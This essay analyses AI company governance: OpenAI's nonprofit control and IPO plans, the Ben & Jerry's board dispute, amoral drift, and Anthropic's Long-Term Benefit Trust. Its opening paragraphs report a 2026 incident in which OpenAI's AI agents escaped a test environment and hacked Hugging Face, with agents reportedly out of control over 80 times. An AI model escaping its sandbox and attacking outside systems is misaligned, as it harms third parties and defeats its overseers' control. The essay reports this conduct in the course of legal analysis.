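On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who had worked with Jennings on the 2025 review, sued OpenAI over an incident in July. The company's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bonta alleges that OpenAI made deceptive promises about safety and that its conduct is a public nuisance (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from its allegedly risky practices. OpenAI replied that he was singling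 it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

The claims in the press reports rest on laws that apply to any company doing business in California, whether or not a charity controls it. Bonta could therefore have brought much the same case if the 2025 negotiations had never happened, and we may learn little from the case about whether a court would enforce the commitments.

It does suggest that enforcing them could be hard. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is right, even a state official with the power to demand documents had trouble finding out what had gone wrong.

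OpenAI also moved towards selling shares to the public. On 8 June 2026 it announced that it had confidentially filed preliminary paperwork for a listing, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). In September Altman ruled out listing that year. Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026) describes an interview in which Altman said that "given everything happening with safety" it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". In November Brockman said that OpenAI would be ready in 2027.

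Altman may have meant what he said about safety, but OpenAI could also afford to wait. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* that the company was in talks to raise about $30 billion privately at a valuation above $1.4 trillion. The delay is therefore weak evidence against Lipton's view that the need for investment will decide how the company behaves. Better evidence would be a decision to put safety first when doing so cost OpenAI money it could not easily replace.

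A stock market listing would let more shareholders sue to enforce the balancing duty. At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, shareholders in a private OpenAI would need $28 billion of stock to sue. If it were listed, they would need only $2 million, which a pension fund or a wealthy critic could easily buy. They would still have to overcome the protections section 365 gives directors. Many of the new shareholders would have bought the stock for the financial return, and one of them could use the same section to argue that the board had given the mission too much weight.

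## Can a company's legal structure hold it to a mission?

Lipton complained that almost nobody can make the directors of a public benefit corporation put the mission first. Companies have also tried other ways to bind themselves to a mission. Ben & Jerry's relied on a contract, Anthropic relies on a trust, and OpenAI still has a charity at the top. Their experience is a better test of her view than the wording of one Delaware statute.

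### Internal rules and outside regulation

Corporate lawyers usually separate a company's internal rules, which cover directors, managers and shareholders, from the external rules that governments impose on everyone, such as pollution limits. Lipton has written about this division at least twice. Her University of Colorado Law School CV lists *Beyond Internal and External* (2020), a "taxonomy of mechanisms for regulating corporate conduct", and a 2024 chapter on corporate purpose and the "blurred boundaries" between the two. She apparently doesn't see a clean choice between internal and external rules.

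Other titles point towards outside regulation. *Not Everything Is About Investors* is subtitled "The Case for Mandatory Stakeholder Disclosure", where stakeholders are the people a company affects, such as employees and customers. A legislature or regulator would have to impose such a rule, and it could bind companies that never adopted a mission. *Every Billionaire Is a Policy Failure* (2024) presents billionaires as a result of failed public policy. Titles are thin evidence for a whole theory, but these fit her remarks on OpenAI. Someone who thinks a PBC's mission is nearly unenforceable has good reason to want rules that don't depend on the company's own directors.

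One weakness of the October 2025 deal is that the attorneys general rely on OpenAI for information. Disclosure would help with that, but it would not give anyone new power to act on what they learned.

### Ben & Jerry's and its independent board

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to keep a separate board to protect the ice-cream maker's social mission. Fried and Reiter (2026) describe the contract in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. Unilever filled two of the board's eleven seats. The other nine belonged to independent directors, who chose their own successors and could be removed only by a majority of their group.

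These directors had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. They allocated the company's charitable giving, and the board could block any use or licensing of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance, operations and everything else the contract did not assign to the board.

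For about twenty years the two sides mostly kept their disputes private. The board says that in 2008 it persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Vermont. Then in July 2021 it decided to stop sales in Jewish settlements in the West Bank and parts of East Jerusalem, and Ben & Jerry's told its Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, that his licence would end the following year. Several American states sold their Unilever holdings in response. Fried and Reiter also point to a fall of almost $10 billion in Unilever's market value, but the company published disappointing results around the same time, so it is hard to know how much of the fall the boycott caused.

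In June 2022 Unilever gave Zinger the rights to keep selling the ice cream permanently under Hebrew and Arabic names. The Ben & Jerry's board sued Unilever, the company's parent. "Unprecedented doesn't begin to describe it," Lipton told the Wall Street Journal, according to Tulane Law School's *Tulane Law Professor Lipton on Ben & Jerry's*.

The two sides settled that December, but the board sued again in 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that it accused Unilever of blocking four public calls for a cease-fire in Gaza. Unilever then moved its ice-cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, which introduced a retroactive nine-year term limit. The limit removed the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other directors, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. By January 2026 only two directors were left, both linked to the parent company or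 Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

The former directors are challenging their removal in court, and the case is still pending, according to Moneywise. Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026) accuses Unilever of a campaign of threats that included freezing the directors' pay. Unilever has denied similar claims.

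Lipton traced the dispute between Ben & Jerry's and Unilever to how the contract divided authority. "It's very unclear where that line is," she said in Michigan Public's *Ben & Jerry's co-founder Jerry Greenfield resigns over dispute with owner Unilever* (2025). The board would call a decision part of its social responsibility, and Unilever would call it operational. Deciding where to sell ice cream is both. When the two sides disagree, the one that runs the staff and the bank accounts can act at once, while the other has to go to court.

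OpenAI could face the same problem, because its directors must ignore profit only on "safety and security issues". But Fried and Reiter note that the attorneys general defined these issues to include all actions and decisions of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The committee therefore seems able to settle many disputes over what counts as a safety and security issue by taking up the matter itself, a power that the Ben & Jerry's board did not have.

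Most critics worry that people like the Ben & Jerry's directors will do too little, but Fried and Reiter think they may also do too much. They call such people "guardians", and say that guardians who answer to nobody can harm investors and also defeat their own mission. Zinger ended up with stronger rights than he had before the Ben & Jerry's boycott. At OpenAI, Altman returned as chief executive and several safety-minded researchers left.

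Their evidence also suggests that the board may have had too little power rather than too much, since Unilever controlled the business and could therefore override the board. Two failures are also a small sample, and one came after the arrangement had worked tolerably for two decades. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in an arbitration related to the dispute.

### Who pushes a company off its mission?

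Mission drift is an organisation's gradual shift from its stated purpose to another, usually profit. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described a version in listed companies that they called "amoral drift". *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, applies their idea to OpenAI and Anthropic.

Hart and Zingales start with a takeover. Suppose a bidder offers $110 a share for a company trading at $100 and plans to raise profits by letting it pollute. An investor with 100 shares would gain $1,000 by selling, but she would pay $5,000 to prevent the pollution. If the decision were hers alone, she would refuse. If there is only one chance in 10,000 that her shares decide the outcome, refusing is worth

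$5,000 ÷ 10,000 = 50 cents,

so she sells, and so do others like her. Directors who want to keep control will then start polluting before a bidder appears.

The usual remedy is to take power away from shareholders, which both AI companies did. The Harvard chapter argues that the companies overlooked employees and suppliers with large stakes in future profits, whom it calls "superstakeholders". An AI company can't easily replace its best researchers or its source of computing power. If these people and firms also expect to profit from its growth, they have the means and a motive to push it towards commercial goals, as the staff and Microsoft did in November 2023.

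This extends Lipton's view, which puts more weight on the need for investment. It also makes the 2025 conversion look worse because, under the chapter's theory, employees who hold ordinary stock with no profit cap have more reason to resist a costly delay.

Employees and suppliers would have power over a company even without owning shares. A researcher on a salary can still resign, and Microsoft would have controlled the computers even if it had owned no part of OpenAI. Taking away their stakes would weaken one motive for using that power, but they would still have it. It would probably also send researchers to companies that still paid in stock.

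The chapter finds more encouraging evidence in Europe, where foundations own many successful companies. Some studies suggest that these companies resist commercial pressure better when the foundation's directors are separate from the company's managers, which would count against OpenAI's overlapping boards. But Fried and Reiter doubt that we can learn much about AI from such examples. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls the Danish drug maker, uses the company's profits to pay for medical research and other good works, so its mission seldom conflicts with making money. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, might have to block a profitable product to carry out its mission.

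### Should governments rely on these structures?

Weiss considers whether governments should encourage or require AI companies to adopt such structures, and whether they should intervene when a company dismantles one. His two conditions are that the structure must change decisions that would otherwise neglect safety or ethics, and that it must not do more harm than good by driving away the money and talent that useful AI needs. He thinks the best-known examples struggle to meet either condition.

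Weiss identifies a problem of competence in addition to the informal pressure that defeated OpenAI's board. Directors may approve a dangerous product because they want the money or because they fail to see the danger. Independent outsiders are less likely to approve it for the money, but they may be more likely to miss the danger, because they know less about the technology than the founders do.

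He also thinks profit caps could make investors less patient. Suppose releasing a product now would bring an investor a certain $800 million, while delaying it for safety work would give an even chance of $2.4 billion or nothing. The delay is worth $1.2 billion on average, so an investor without a cap might accept it. With a cap of $1 billion, the delay is worth only $500 million on average, and the investor would prefer an immediate release. For the same reason, a capped investor would be less drawn to a reckless gamble with an enormous payoff, so a cap could help or harm safety depending on which choice carried the bigger financial risk.

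Weiss comes close to Lipton's view that the public declaration was the only reason to choose a PBC. He points to the freedom that directors of ordinary corporations already have, and adds that investors in a startup can agree not to sue and that in Silicon Valley the damage to their reputations deters most of them from suing anyway.

The best reply to Weiss is that formal control can matter even when directors fail to use it. The attorneys general could bargain with OpenAI in 2025 because a charity controlled the business. If Altman and his co-founders had set up an ordinary company in 2015, the attorneys general would have had much less say in its reorganisation.

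Weiss's concern about money also looks weaker for the leading companies. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 with its trust in place, but OpenAI's investors insisted on removing the profit cap. Investors seem to mind limits on their returns more than unusual boards, at least when they expect a company to grow very fast.

### What charity law adds

A charity's directors can't drop its purpose merely by agreeing to, the way the parties to a contract can renegotiate it. In an article in The Conversation that Fried and Reiter cite, the nonprofit-law scholars Jill Horwitz, Ellen Aprill and Rose Chan Loui wrote that OpenAI would face legal complications if it tried to end the nonprofit's control. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025) argues that a charity may abandon its purposes only under certain conditions, which OpenAI probably did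 not meet.

OpenAI's reversal in May 2025 partly supports this view, although the company still removed its profit cap. Lipton had relied on the same body of law when she said that OpenAI didn't have to sell to Musk. She could therefore doubt PBCs and still have some confidence in charities.

But charity law works only if people are willing to use it. According to *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, protecting the charity's purposes depends on how its directors exercise their fiduciary duties. Leff likewise writes in ProMarket that nonprofit law leaves the most important decisions to disinterested private people, with very little oversight by regulators. When the directors themselves want to give up control, as OpenAI's did in December 2024, the attorneys general are almost the only check left. The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita considers those offices too busy and understaffed to police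 charities properly. Delaware reviewed OpenAI's plans at length, but a less famous charity could hardly count on that much attention.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a PBC with no charity above it, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints a majority of its directors. The Trust is a purpose trust, in which trustees hold property to serve a stated aim instead of named people. Here the property is a special class of shares that carries votes for directors but pays no dividends. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. In January 2026 there were three trustees, out of a maximum of five.

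By April 2026 the trust could appoint four of the seven directors. But for matters listed in a private agreement with investors, the board may need either the consent of a director chosen by certain investors or the votes of at least 61% of all directors. Four out of seven is 57%, so the trust's appointees could not reach that threshold alone.

A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also rewrite the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic has not published the threshold, though its advisers say it rises over time. Fried and Reiter call this power a "kill switch". They think it makes a crisis like OpenAI's much less likely but also makes the trustees more likely to do too little.

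It is also unclear who would object if the trustees neglected the mission. The company and some large, long-standing stockholders can sue them. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that stockholders might sue trustees who harmed the company, but would be unlikely to sue trustees who allowed an unsafe product that made money. The trust is not a charity, so attorneys general do not supervise it as they do OpenAI.

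Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, drew attention to the founders' power in October 2026. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) listed founder control first in their headline, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special Class F share, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. The trust will take charge only once enough founders leave.

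Lipton said in December 2024 that a PBC's controlling shareholders decide how seriously it takes its mission, which applies directly to Anthropic. Its seven founders each owned a little under 2% of the company early in 2026, or less than 14% together, so their control comes from the special share rather than the size of their investment. Each founder's stake was still worth about $7 billion, so the people who can overrule the trust are the insiders with large stakes whom the Harvard chapter warns about.

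Weiss's point about competence favours the founders, since they probably understand a dangerous model better than outside trustees would. But the public then has to rely on the founders' judgement and good faith, and an independent trust was supposed to reduce that reliance.

Anthropic also has $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, according to Hoffman and colleagues' report on the filing. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion, so it will need new investment or fast-growing sales to cover the leases. A long pause for safety could put both the investment and the sales at risk.
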